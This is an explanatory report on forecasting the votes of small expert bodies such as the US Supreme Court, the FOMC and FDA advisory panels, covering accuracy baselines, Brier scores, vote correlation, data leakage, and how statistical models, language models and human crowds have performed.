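# Can AI systems predict the votes of small expert committees and courts?

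## What is being predicted and how a prediction is scored

Small groups of named experts make many important decisions by voting. Nine justices settle disputed points of American law, twelve officials set the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and panels of outside physicians and scientists advise the US drug regulator on new medicines. People have long tried to forecast such votes. Stiglitz (2026) recounts in *The Predictable Court* that scholars were applying computational methods to judges' votes by the 1940s and 1950s. Half a century earlier, the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes had defined the law as a set of prophecies about what courts will do. The newest forecasting tools are language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce text.

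For a forecaster, the features these bodies share matter more than their subjects. Each body has a small number of publicly named members, whose individual votes go on the record. It repeatedly considers the same sort of question, and a fixed rule, normally a majority, turns the votes into a decision or a formal recommendation. A forecaster therefore has comparable past decisions to learn from, a result that nobody can dispute, and a separate right answer for every member. Not every court has all these features. The Court of Justice of the European Union, Stiglitz notes, publishes a single unsigned opinion and no dissents (votes against the decision the body adopts), so a forecaster could score a prediction of the ruling but not of any one judge's vote.

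### Three bodies that vote on the record

The US Supreme Court has nine justices, who mostly review the rulings of lower courts. Losing parties send them more than 7,000 petitions a year, according to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*. The justices can turn down nearly all of them; the exceptions include boundary disputes between states and certain redistricting appeals, according to SCOTUSblog. The court takes a case if at least four justices vote to hear it. After written briefs and an oral argument, the justices meet in private and vote, the chief justice first and the newest member last. A majority affirms or reverses the lower court's ruling, and a tie leaves it standing. Justices can still switch sides while draft opinions circulate. In most recent terms, the court has issued only fifty to sixty such decisions.

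The justices usually reverse the lower court because they choose which cases to hear. They have little reason to hear a case if they think the lower court was right, so they tend to accept cases in which some of them already doubt the ruling. This does not guarantee reversal, because accepting a case takes four votes and deciding it takes five. The Federal Judicial Center traces that gap to the justices' testimony to Congress, which treated accepting a case as a preliminary step that should need less support than winning one. Even so, by Stiglitz's count, 65 percent of votes were for reversal and 73 percent of cases ended in reversal in the term that began in October 2024.

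The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the target for the rate at which American banks lend to each other overnight. The Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC* lists twelve voters: the seven governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven Reserve Bank presidents, who rotate yearly. Staff economists present forecasts, members give their views of the economy, the chair proposes a rate, and the committee votes on it. Nearly everyone votes yes. Madeira and Madeira (2019), in *The effect of FOMC votes on financial markets*, counted dissents in fewer than 6 percent of votes between 1994 and 2018. Dissent has increased since. Three members voted against Kevin Warsh at his second meeting as chair, in July 2026, and Reuters' *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (2026) reported that no Fed leader since the 1970s had met so much opposition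 so early.

FOMC members sometimes vote for a rate proposal they disagree with. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members said in meetings from 1989 to 1997 with how they voted. In her corrected figures, 11.8 percent of voting members spoke against the chair's rate proposal, but only 7.5 percent of official votes were dissents. She suggests that members dissent only when their disagreement passes a threshold. A forecaster who knew every member's views but not their thresholds would therefore predict too many dissents.

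The third body is a group of advisory committees convened by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their members are medical professionals, scientists, patient advocates and industry representatives, and the FDA asks them to vote on questions such as whether it should approve a product. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* notes that the votes do not bind the agency. The FDA generally follows them, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Advisory Committees* (2024), though it approved the drug Aduhelm against clear committee opposition. Selection matters here too, because the FDA decides what to refer. Of the drugs it approved in 2010, 55 percent had gone to a committee, compared with 6 percent in 2021. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends a uniform way of voting but leaves open when a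 committee should vote. The FDA (2026) has also begun a nationwide drive to recruit new members, who will have no voting history on these panels.

### Outcome, votes, split, dissenters

"Predicting the committee" can mean predicting the outcome (reverse, hold rates, recommend approval), each member's vote, the split between the two sides, or which members will dissent. Predictions are right about one of these and wrong about another more often than one might expect.

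Take the FOMC meeting of October 28, 2026, at which the committee kept its rate at 3.75 to 4 percent by ten votes to two. Analysts widely expected the hold, reports Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*. The two dissenters, Cleveland Fed President Beth Hammack and Governor Lisa Cook, both wanted a quarter-point rise. Hammack's vote did not surprise Laura Ullrich, an economist formerly at the Richmond Fed, who had heard Hammack set out her views at a conference two weeks earlier. Cook's did. Cook had never dissented since joining the board in 2022, and the last time a governor and a Reserve Bank president had dissented on the same side was October 1992. Here is how three imaginary forecasts of that meeting would have scored:

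| Forecast | Outcome | Votes right, of 12 | Split | Dissenters found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, no dissents | right | 10 | wrong | 0 of 2 |
| Hold, Hammack dissents | right | 11 | wrong | 1 of 2 |
| Hold, Hammack and Kashkari dissent | right | 10 | right | 1 of 2 |

The last forecast gets the split exactly right but gets no more individual votes right than the forecast of unanimity. Neel Kashkari, the Minneapolis president, is a plausible wrong guess because he dissented in April. At that meeting, one governor, Stephen Miran, wanted a rate cut, while Hammack, Kashkari and the Dallas president, Lorie Logan, objected to wording in the statement that signalled cuts to come. A forecast of "four dissents" would have been correct but would not have shown that the dissenters disagreed with the majority in opposite directions.

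A forecaster who predicted that every member would side with the chair at every meeting between 1994 and 2018 would have got more than 94 percent of votes right. But they would never have identified a dissenter, and would have got the split wrong in the 40.3 percent of meetings in which Madeira and Madeira found at least one dissent.

Vote-level accuracy is the share of individual votes predicted correctly. Outcome-level accuracy, or case-level accuracy for courts, is the share of the body's decisions predicted correctly. In a close case, such as one where five justices vote to reverse and four to affirm, a forecast that misjudges only one member of the majority gets eight of the nine votes right but the case wrong. If all nine vote to reverse, a forecast of 5–4 for reversal gets the case right but only five of the votes. The two measures can also rank two forecasters in opposite order. In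 the October 2024 term, a crowd of human forecasters beat Stiglitz's model on votes but lost to it on cases.

An FDA panel's recommendation is a separate event from the agency's later decision, and a good forecast of the decision may reflect little understanding of the panel. The panels' own votes range from unanimous to narrowly divided. Panelists supported Moderna's flu vaccine unanimously, which left no split to predict (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). A month later, panelists only narrowly endorsed broader use of four peptides (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

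### Accuracy and the naive baseline

Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. Accuracy alone is very weak evidence of skill, because some outcomes are so common that anyone can score well by predicting them. Researchers therefore usually compare it with a naive baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome. That outcome is "reverse" for the Supreme Court and "hold" for the FOMC. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) assembles a set of 218 FOMC meetings from 2000 to June 2026. The committee changed its rate at 74 of them, so a forecaster who always predicted "hold" would have been right 66 percent of the time.

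If a court reverses in 42 of 60 cases, a naive baseline that always predicts reversal is 70 percent accurate. A model that predicts 48 of the 60 outcomes correctly is 80 percent accurate, a gain of six cases, or ten percentage points.

Six decisions is not many. The standard error of an accuracy *a* measured on *N* independent decisions, which gauges how far luck alone tends to move it, is

√( *a*(1 − *a*) / *N* ) = √( 0.8 × 0.2 / 60 ) ≈ 0.052,

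or about five points. Two standard errors either side of 80 percent gives a range of roughly 70 to 90, and the bottom of that range is the baseline.

That check is a little crude because the model and the naive forecaster faced the same 60 cases, so their results can differ only where the model predicted "affirm". Suppose it did so 12 times and was right nine times and wrong three times, for the net gain of six. A fair coin tossed 12 times gives a split at least that lopsided, either way, about 15 percent of the time. If the model had instead predicted "affirm" only six times and been right every time, the gain would be the same, but six coin tosses would give a split that lopsided only about 3 percent of the time. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore provide quite different evidence of skill, and a reader can't tell which is stronger from the published accuracy figures.

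Counting votes instead of cases gives a larger sample, since 60 cases with nine justices make 540 votes, but predictions for votes in the same case tend to be right or wrong together. If *r* is the correlation between correct predictions within a case, the 540 votes carry about as much information as 540 / (1 + 8*r*) independent ones, or about 159 when *r* is 0.3.

Real samples are no bigger than the invented one. Stiglitz's test term had fewer than sixty cases, and he warns that estimates from it are noisy. The FOMC meets eight times a year. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh announces that one meeting in 2027 will have no rate vote and that he expects two such meetings in 2028.

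For rare events such as dissents, researchers add two measures that accuracy conceals. Precision is the share of predicted dissents that really occurred, and recall is the share of real dissents that the forecaster predicted. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall).

Anyone who always predicts agreement has zero recall for disagreements, however high their accuracy. The same measures apply to affirmances on a court that mostly reverses.

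### Scoring probabilities

Accuracy also treats a hesitant forecast and a certain one alike. The Brier score does not. It is the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened,

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the probability given to reversal in case *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the court reversed and 0 if it affirmed. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and saying 50 percent every time earns 0.25.

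In the invented court, a forecaster who states the base rate (how often an outcome has occurred in comparable decisions) gives every case a 0.7 chance of reversal. The squared gap is 0.09 in the 70 percent of cases that end in reversal and 0.49 in the rest, which averages to 0.21. In general the answer is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.7 × 0.3. The skill score measures improvement on that figure:

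skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / Brier score of always stating the base rate).

With the same 48 correct calls out of 60, the model's scores vary with its confidence. If it assigns 80 percent to every call, its Brier score is 0.16 and its skill score is about 24 percent. At 99 percent, the heavy penalty for the twelve misses raises the Brier score to 0.196 and lowers the skill score to about 7 percent. At 55 percent, the Brier score is 0.2225, which is worse than always predicting the base rate.

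Stiglitz compares his model's vote-level Brier score with 0.35, the score of a forecaster who always declares reversal certain. A forecaster who always gave the 65 percent base rate as the probability of reversal would have scored about 0.23, which is much harder to beat. A base rate taken from the test cases also involves some hindsight. In the invented court, a forecaster using an earlier rate of 65 percent would have scored 0.2125 instead of 0.21. That loss is trivial, but it grows with the square of the error in the base rate.

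The error is sometimes large, depending on the reference class, the set of past decisions from which the forecaster takes the base rate. Thornton and Wheelock (2014), in *Making sense of dissents*, report that FOMC dissents were rare for the committee's first twenty years from 1936, began to increase in the late 1950s and rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The dissent rate from a decade with few dissents would have been a poor forecast for 1980, and probably for 2026 as well.

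Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the cases given an 80 percent chance of reversal, about 80 percent should end in reversal. To measure calibration, researchers sort forecasts into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and average those gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Stiglitz used ten bins for about 500 votes but only three for 56 cases, because finer bins would have held too few cases to give a meaningful result. Good calibration is not enough by itself either, since a forecaster who says 0.7 for all 60 cases in the invented court is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which cases will end in reversal.

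### From members' probabilities to an outcome

A model that forecasts each member's vote separately has to combine nine or twelve probabilities into one. How it combines them depends on whether members' votes are correlated.

Suppose each of nine justices will vote to reverse with probability 0.6. If the votes are independent, the chance that at least five reverse is

Σ (from *k* = 5 to 9) C(9, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9−*k*) ≈ 0.73,

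where C(9, *k*) counts the ways to pick *k* justices out of nine. If the nine always vote together, the court is in effect one person and the chance is 0.60. No justice's own probability has changed. A forecaster who predicts "reverse" for everybody can expect 60 percent of votes right in either world, and yet expects 73 percent of cases right in one and 60 percent in the other. Vote-level accuracy can't tell the two apart.

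Actual courts fall somewhere in between, and Stiglitz handles this with a device from finance called a one-factor Gaussian copula. Each justice gets a hidden score,

*Zᵢ* = √ρ × *M* + √(1 − ρ) × *εᵢ*,

in which *M* is a random shock common to the whole bench, *εᵢ* is a random shock private to justice *i*, and ρ sets how much the common part counts. The justice votes to reverse if the score falls below a cut-off that reproduces his or her individual probability. Stiglitz runs 10,000 simulated votes per case and takes the share that end in reversal, having tuned the strength of the dependence on validation data. With nine justices at 0.6 and ρ at 0.5, the chance of reversal comes out at about 63 percent, much closer to lockstep than to independence.

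Forecasts of the vote split are even more sensitive to correlation between justices. If nine justices voted independently, each with a 0.6 probability of favoring a given side, they would all agree in about one case in a hundred. Of the 54 cases whose margins Stiglitz tabulates for the October 2024 term, 23 were 9–0. Some of that unanimity must come from easy cases, in which each justice's own probability was already near zero or one, so the share of unanimous cases does not directly measure correlation. But a model that assumed independent votes with middling probabilities would have predicted almost none of these unanimous decisions.

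Voting procedure can raise or lower the correlation between members' votes. Justices vote in order of seniority, so later voters have heard the earlier votes. The FDA moved some of its panels to simultaneous voting, which let members vote without being influenced by others' votes, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007). But members of those panels still hear the same presentations and discussion, so their votes can hardly be independent.

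### Leakage and the training cutoff

Most evidence on machine forecasting comes from backtests, which run a method on decisions the body has already made. The danger is leakage, meaning that information about the outcome reaches the model before it predicts.

Leakage can be subtle. Statistical models are often tested on a random sample of cases and trained on the rest. Stiglitz argues that this is a mistake for courts, because cases in one term share influences, such as the public mood or relations among the justices, and a model trained on half of a term learns these influences and applies them to the other half. He instead trains on the terms from 2010 to 2023 and tests on the held-out 2024 term. He also withholds the date of each decision, which earlier models used. A divided court may take longer to rule, so the date gives the model a hint about the vote that isn't available on the day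 of argument.

Language models bring a larger problem because their training text includes news reports of old rulings and rate decisions. Only decisions made after a model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text it was trained on, offer a clean test. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of one task, doesn't remove what the model learned earlier. A second model used to prepare the data can also reveal the result. Stiglitz used leading language models to extract features from briefs and transcripts for his own model. If the training text of those language models included material from after a ruling, their summaries of the briefs could reflect the result.

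Kazinnik and Sinclair tested whether their simulated FOMC benefits from already knowing the decisions it predicts. The simulation runs on a language model with a cutoff of October 2023, and the model could often recall the real decisions when asked directly about past meetings. The simulation's average error was 8.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for meetings before the cutoff and 9.1 for those after, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Its largest errors came at well-known emergency meetings whose results the model recalled correctly when asked, which would be unlikely if the simulation simply retrieved answers from memory. This is decent evidence, but only about twenty of the 218 meetings came after the cutoff, so the comparison could miss a modest effect. Forecasts published before the vote avoid the problem entirely, and Stiglitz has been posting his own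 for the term that began in October 2025.

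## Statistical models built from Supreme Court voting records

In the best-known contest between a statistical model and human experts, two political scientists, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn, and two law professors, Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim, tried to predict every decision of the term that began in October 2002. They posted the forecasts online before the justices heard the cases. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) reports that the model got 75 percent of the cases right and the experts got 59 percent. The model and the experts were about equally accurate on individual votes, though, and the model probably did no better than a forecaster who always predicted reversal.

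### Eleven trees and 83 experts

The researchers built their model from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. For each case they recorded six facts available before oral argument: the circuit (regional appeals court) it came from, its subject area, the type of petitioner (the party asking the justices to overturn the ruling), the type of respondent (the party defending it), whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner claimed that a law or practice was unconstitutional.

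An algorithm then turned those cases into classification trees, which are flow charts that divide cases step by step. The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor predicted that she would vote to reverse any liberal lower-court ruling. If the ruling was conservative, the prediction depended on further details, such as whether the case came from the Second Circuit, whose conservative rulings she tended to affirm. The researchers warn against interpreting such branches as causal. The Second Circuit pattern may only reflect which of that circuit's cases the justices chose to hear.

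The full model had eleven trees. Two of them tested whether a case looked like a unanimous liberal decision or a unanimous conservative one. If exactly one test was positive, the model forecast that unanimous decision. Otherwise, nine more trees, one for each justice, forecast the individual votes, and some of these trees used other justices' predicted votes as inputs. The trees forecast liberal or conservative votes, which the researchers converted into "affirm" or "reverse" by checking the direction of the lower court's ruling, according to the project's page at Washington University in St. Louis.

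The model can't distinguish between cases that match on all six facts. Two of the term's cases challenged the use of race in University of Michigan admissions, one at the undergraduate college and the other at the law school. Their six facts were the same, so the model predicted reversal in both. The justices struck down the undergraduate policy but upheld the law school's. One of the experts correctly predicted the law school result, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Supreme Court decisions predicted by online computer program*.

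Those experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of the 83 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. They also made their predictions before argument. They predicted cases in their own specialties, did not confer, and could consult anything they liked.

Posting forecasts in advance should rule out leakage, but the researchers later replaced the model's original postings because a bug in the code that ran cases through the finished trees had garbled them. The trees did not change, and the published score presumably reflects the corrected forecasts.

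### Level on votes, far apart on cases

The model correctly predicted the outcomes of 51 of the 68 cases the researchers could score (75 percent), while 101 of the experts' 171 individual predictions were right (59.1 percent). For the justices' votes, the model was right on 400 of 600 (66.7 percent) and the experts on 1,015 of 1,494 (67.9 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

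The model's advantage over the experts in predicting case outcomes came largely from the justices near the ideological center. The experts were most accurate on the most ideological justices and least accurate on O'Connor, whose vote often decided close cases. An expert who mispredicts only her vote in a 5–4 case probably gets the outcome wrong too. The model did much better than the experts on O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and William Rehnquist.

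In some other cases, the experts predicted many more votes correctly than the model did. *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete* turned on a technical question about moving lawsuits from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the justices would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal, so each expert got nine votes right and the model got four. When only votes are counted, that five-vote advantage offsets five close cases in which an expert mispredicts only O'Connor. The experts did significantly better than the model across the term's judicial power cases, most of which raised similarly narrow procedural points, though there were only eight such cases.

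Swing votes can't explain all of the experts' errors. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011) note in *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes* that the experts got the outcome wrong in 34.7 percent of the term's unanimous decisions, which had no swing vote.

A comparison with the naive baseline of always predicting "reverse" suggests another reason. The contest's published results do not include this baseline, but *9TH CIRCUIT*, Joyner's blog post about one appeals court's record, quotes a count in which the justices reversed or vacated 59 of the 80 judgments they reviewed that term, or 74 percent. At that rate, the baseline would have got about 50 of the contest's 68 cases right, compared with the model's 51. The comparison is rough because the count includes twelve cases that the contest did not score.

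The model and the rule of always predicting "reverse" differ only where the model predicts "affirm", so a lead of one case means that those predictions were right about half the time. Only about a quarter of cases ended in affirmance, so predicting "affirm" for cases picked at random would have been right about a quarter of the time. The trees therefore identified affirmances better than chance, but not well enough to raise overall accuracy.

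If the experts had predicted "reverse" every time, about 126 of their 171 predictions would have been correct, 25 more than they got right. Their predictions to affirm must therefore have been wrong much more often than right, possibly because they judged each dispute on its legal merits and gave too little weight to how the justices choose cases, which is mostly to pick ones they are inclined to reverse.

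The experts' majority view was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21. The other seven were ties, where only two experts had answered and they disagreed. Pooling raised the experts' accuracy from 59 percent to 66 percent if the ties are excluded, but left it at 59 percent if they are counted as errors. The gain without ties is roughly what pooling should produce, since three forecasters who are each right 59 percent of the time and make independent mistakes should reach a correct majority in about 63 or 64 percent of cases. The researchers also guessed how a third expert would have broken each tie, which gave an estimate of 65 percent. The model's lead over that figure was no longer statistically significant, though the pooled experts still trailed the forecaster who always said "reverse".

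### A forest that grows through two centuries

The 2002 trees worked only while the same nine justices sat on the Court. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) wanted a model that would keep working when the Court's membership changed, and they backtested it on decisions from 1816 to 2015.

Their model is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. To predict a term, the researchers train the forest only on earlier terms. They retrain it once a year, so December rulings don't affect its forecasts for the following January. The forest began with 125 trees, and the researchers added five each term until the Court's membership changed, when they started a new forest.

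Most of the inputs come from the Supreme Court Database, in which legal scholars code each case by hand. These inputs include the issue, the parties, the court that previously heard the case, the justices' reason for taking it and the month of argument. Katz and colleagues added running statistics: how often each justice had voted to reverse, how often each had dissented, and how far each justice's usual ideological direction was from that of the ruling under review. In total, each vote had about 1,500 columns of data.

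Katz and colleagues included the time between argument and decision as an input to their model. In each of the three terms before they wrote, nearly all of the ten fastest rulings were unanimous. Stiglitz, as noted earlier, treats using this input as leakage. Katz and colleagues argue that a forecaster can update it as the days go by. That is reasonable for someone forecasting the night before a ruling, but it means that their accuracy figures apply to late forecasts.

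The random forest correctly predicted 70.2 percent of case outcomes and 71.9 percent of justices' votes. Judging that result requires a sensible baseline, which is harder to choose for two centuries than for one term. The court affirmed more often than it reversed for most of its history, and about 60 percent of the cases in the full sample count as affirmances, so always predicting "reverse" would do badly. A rule based on the most common outcome in all earlier terms would do badly on recent cases, because it would still predict "affirm" today. Katz and colleagues instead used the most common outcome of the previous ten terms. They chose ten in hindsight because it worked well, which gives the baseline a small unfair advantage over their model.

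The ten-term rule scored 67.5 percent on cases and 66.2 percent on votes. The random forest beat it by 2.7 points on cases, which is fewer than four more correct predictions per term. That margin is small, but luck can't plausibly explain it over some 28,000 cases. The margin on votes appears to be 5.7 points but may be nearer four, because the paper's breakdown of votes into "reverse" and "not reverse" implies that the forest's accuracy was about 70 percent, not 71.9.

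The forest also missed half of all reversals. Its performance relative to both "always reverse" and the ten-term rule fell in the most recent period, under Chief Justice John Roberts. That period matters more than the 1880s for forecasting the present court.

### Why 83 percent of votes was not a forecast

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo correctly predicted 83 percent of votes on courts that sat between 1953 and 2004. They achieved this accuracy by giving their algorithm the votes of the other eight justices in the same case.

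The algorithm sorts justices into groups and cases into groups. It assumes that the chance of a vote for the petitioner depends only on which group the justice belongs to and which group the case belongs to. If one group of justices has cast *n* of *N* votes for petitioners in one group of cases, the estimate for the next such vote is

(*n* + 1) / (*N* + 2),

so 17 votes out of 18 give a probability of 0.9. Since many groupings could fit the record, the algorithm averages over them and gives more weight to those that fit better. The eight known votes show what kind of case this is, and the ninth justice's history then suggests how he or she votes in cases of that kind.

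Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's algorithm predicts a justice's vote from the other eight votes. All nine become public together, so nobody who needs a forecast has those eight. Anyone who did would already know which side had won, unless the eight were split four to four. Katz and colleagues reject the method as a forecasting tool for this reason, and Guimerà and Sales-Pardo describe it as complementary to forecasting. They also compare their 83 percent accuracy with the 68 percent of the 2002 experts. The comparison is not like for like, because in a unanimous case the algorithm starts with eight identical votes and only has to guess that the ninth will match.

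A fairer baseline predicts each justice's vote by following the majority of the other eight, or by tossing a coin if they are tied. This rule gets 71 percent of votes right overall, but its expected score in 5–4 cases is only 28 percent. It is wrong for all four dissenters, because the other eight justices split five to three against each of them. For each of the five justices in the majority, the other eight are tied, so the coin toss is right half the time. That gives an expected 2.5 correct votes out of nine. The block algorithm got 77 percent of the votes right in 5–4 cases.

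The researchers also shuffled the votes among the justices within each case, which kept every tally but removed any tendency of particular justices to vote together. On the shuffled courts, both methods scored 71 percent. The twelve extra points on the real courts therefore measure how consistently certain justices vote together in certain kinds of case. A forecaster can use this consistency when combining nine separate probabilities into one, but cannot reach 83 percent accuracy before the ruling.

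### Questions from the bench

Oral argument gives forecasters more recent evidence than the facts of the case. Justices tend to press the side they are inclined to vote against, so the pattern of their questions may indicate how they will vote. In *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) combined the Supreme Court Database with 55 variables drawn from argument transcripts. Boosting trains many simple trees one after another, giving extra weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong, and combines all the trees to produce the final forecast.

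For cases from 2005 to 2015, they report the following accuracy:

| Information used | Cases right |
|---|---|
| None (always pick the petitioner) | 68.0% |
| Case facts only | 60.6% |
| Oral argument only | 72.5% |
| Case facts and oral argument | 74.0% |

Using case facts alone, the boosted trees did seven points worse than a baseline that ignored the facts. The other models that Kaufman and colleagues tested on case facts also failed to beat this baseline. One of them, {Marshall}+, was an earlier version of the Katz forest that had originally used information from after argument, such as the month of the ruling. Its accuracy returned to roughly the published level only when the researchers restored that information.

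The combined model's six-point margin amounts to about five more cases predicted correctly in a term of 80. Kaufman and colleagues say seven, but their percentages don't support that figure. The margin was largest in 6–3 decisions, at 13 points, but was only four or five points in 5–4 decisions.

The 74 percent figure should be adjusted downward, although it is hard to say by how much. The researchers shuffled all the cases from 2005 to 2015 into ten parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other nine. A model predicting a case from the 2009 term had therefore already trained on about nine-tenths of that term's other cases, as well as many from later terms. Stiglitz held out a whole term to avoid this within-term leakage.

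A rival model called CourtCast scored higher when Kaufman and colleagues reran it than when its creators tested it on a single split of the data. Shuffling might explain all of the improvement or none of it, because the rerun also used more years of training data and more accurate data.

The database may also leak information about the outcome, because its coders assign some labels, such as the issue area, after the ruling. Kaufman and colleagues see no way this would change the coding. But if the parties argue about a right and the justices decide the case on jurisdiction, a coder who has read the opinion might well choose a different label from one who has read only the briefs. The 2002 contest avoided this problem by coding issue areas from the petitioner's brief.

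Gandall, Haley and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Precedent*, trained a model on the emotional tone and other psychological features of the language in the briefs and reported an AUC of 0.81. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and random guessing scores 0.5. A model can rank cases fairly well and still make no more correct predictions than always predicting reversal, so this AUC doesn't show whether the model beats that baseline.

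The most recent work on questioning, Feldman's *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (2026), examines 495 individual votes in 56 signed decisions from cases argued between October 2025 and April 2026. It tests several ways of reading an argument, including the number of words and speaking turns directed at each side, measures adjusted for each justice, and patterns across the whole bench. It compares these with the justices' Martin–Quinn scores (estimates of ideology that two of the 2002 researchers devised), with models that combine ideology and argument, and with always picking the petitioner. Feldman notes that petitioners have historically won 66 percent of the time or more.

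His examples suggest that the signal from oral argument is uneven. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, reporters who heard the argument expected the conservative majority to weaken the Voting Rights Act, and the decision did so. In *Trump v. Barbara*, the justices sounded skeptical of the president's effort to restrict birthright citizenship, and he lost, but it was much harder to tell which justices would join the majority. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the argument was misleading. The Associated Press reported that the court seemed inclined to allow geofence warrants, which police use to obtain location records for phones in a given area. The justices later ruled 6–3 that obtaining Okello Chatrie's records was a search, a result described in one account as somewhat surprising.

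A simple count of ideological blocs can also fail, as in *Learning Resources*, from the same term. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberal justices, while Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented. Empirical SCOTUS's *What Oral Argument Convey About The 2025/2026 Supreme Court Term* (2026) concludes that oral argument did not predict this result in any simple way based on blocs.

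### The older models on the 2024 term

These studies scored their models on different years, with different reversal rates, so their published accuracy figures can't be used to rank them. Stiglitz therefore rebuilt two of the older models and ran them on the term that began in October 2024 to compare them with his own language model. The justices reversed in 41 of the 56 cases in his sample and cast 328 of their 501 votes for reversal.

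| Method, tested on the October 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 65% | 73% |
| Katz and colleagues' forest | 68% | 75% |
| The same forest, using only what is known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| The 2002 trees, adapted | 68% | 72% |
| The 2002 trees, trained only on the current bench | 66% | 70% |

In a sample this small, two percentage points equal about one case. The full forest predicted roughly 42 cases correctly, against 41 for the naive baseline, and it lost that one-case lead when Stiglitz removed the information that becomes available only after argument. Neither version of the 2002 trees matched the baseline.

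The older models predicted about 13 more of the 501 votes correctly than the baseline did, a lead of about three points. But with the correlation of 0.3 used in the earlier illustration, those 501 votes carry about as much information as 147 independent ones, and the standard error is close to four points, which is larger than the lead.

Stiglitz's rerun changed both older models. He trained the forest only on cases since 1946. The 2002 method needs a long run of decisions by an unchanged bench, but the present nine justices had sat together for only two terms, so he used every term since Elena Kagan joined the court in 2010 and dropped the links between justices' predicted votes. These changes seem to have helped, since the version limited to the current bench did worse. He also had a rival model to promote, but his main finding, that the older models hardly improve on "always reverse",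 is consistent with the weak recent results that Katz and colleagues reported for their own forest.

The older figures also look different given how often the modern court reverses. An accuracy of 70.2 percent was a real but modest achievement over two centuries in which affirmance was usually more common than reversal. But according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)*, the justices have reversed 71.4 percent of the decisions they have reviewed since 2007, so always predicting reversal would have beaten 70.2 percent. The 75 percent from 2002 is much less impressive for the same reason. Kaufman and colleagues' six-point margin is the largest of the three, but it comes from shuffled cases, and Stiglitz did not rerun their model on the 2024 term.

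The older models may still have learned something. The 2002 trees seem to have picked out affirmances at about twice the rate of chance. A forecaster could have used that to lower the probability of reversal in the cases the trees flagged from, say, 75 percent to 50 percent, which would have improved a Brier score but not accuracy. Stiglitz knows of no earlier Supreme Court forecasting study that reported calibration, so it is unknown whether the older models' probabilities would have beaten the base rate.

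## Human crowds and betting markets on court rulings

The largest record of people forecasting Supreme Court votes comes from FantasySCOTUS, a free online game launched in 2009 by Josh Blackman, one of the three researchers behind the random forest. Attorneys, law students and other followers of the court predict how each justice will vote. They earn ten points for each correct prediction, lose nothing for a wrong one, and give no probabilities. According to Blackman's *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog*, many of the top-ranked players in the early days weren't attorneys. Players can enter a prediction soon after the justices accept a case and change it until the ruling comes out, so they can listen to the oral argument before making their final prediction, which the 2002 experts could not.

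### Four terms of crowd forecasts

Blackman announces the crowd's accuracy after each term on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, in a post congratulating the winner. *Congratulations to Bill Corteal* covers the term that began in October 2021, *Congratulations to Brady Kelly* covers 2022, and *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka* covers both 2023 and 2024.

| Term | Accuracy on cases | Cases right |
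|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 81% | 48 of 59 |
| 2022 | 75% | 42 of 56 |
| 2023 | 83.05% | 49 of 59 |
| 2024 | 76.36% | 42 of 55 |

The case counts for 2023 are the ones that fit Blackman's percentage. In Stiglitz's sample for 2024, the court reversed in 41 of 56 cases. At that rate, always predicting "reverse" would have been right in about 40 of the crowd's 55 cases. The crowd's lead of two cases over this baseline is smaller than the standard error of about three.

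The evidence of skill is stronger over all four terms together, in which the crowd got 181 of 229 cases right, or 79 percent. At Ballotpedia's reversal rate of 71.4 percent for the years since 2007, predicting a reversal every time would have got about 164 right. Luck alone would rarely produce a lead of 17 cases, but the comparison assumes that the court reversed at its usual rate in these four terms. If it reversed 80 percent of the time in 2021, the crowd's 81 percent accuracy for that term shows almost no skill.

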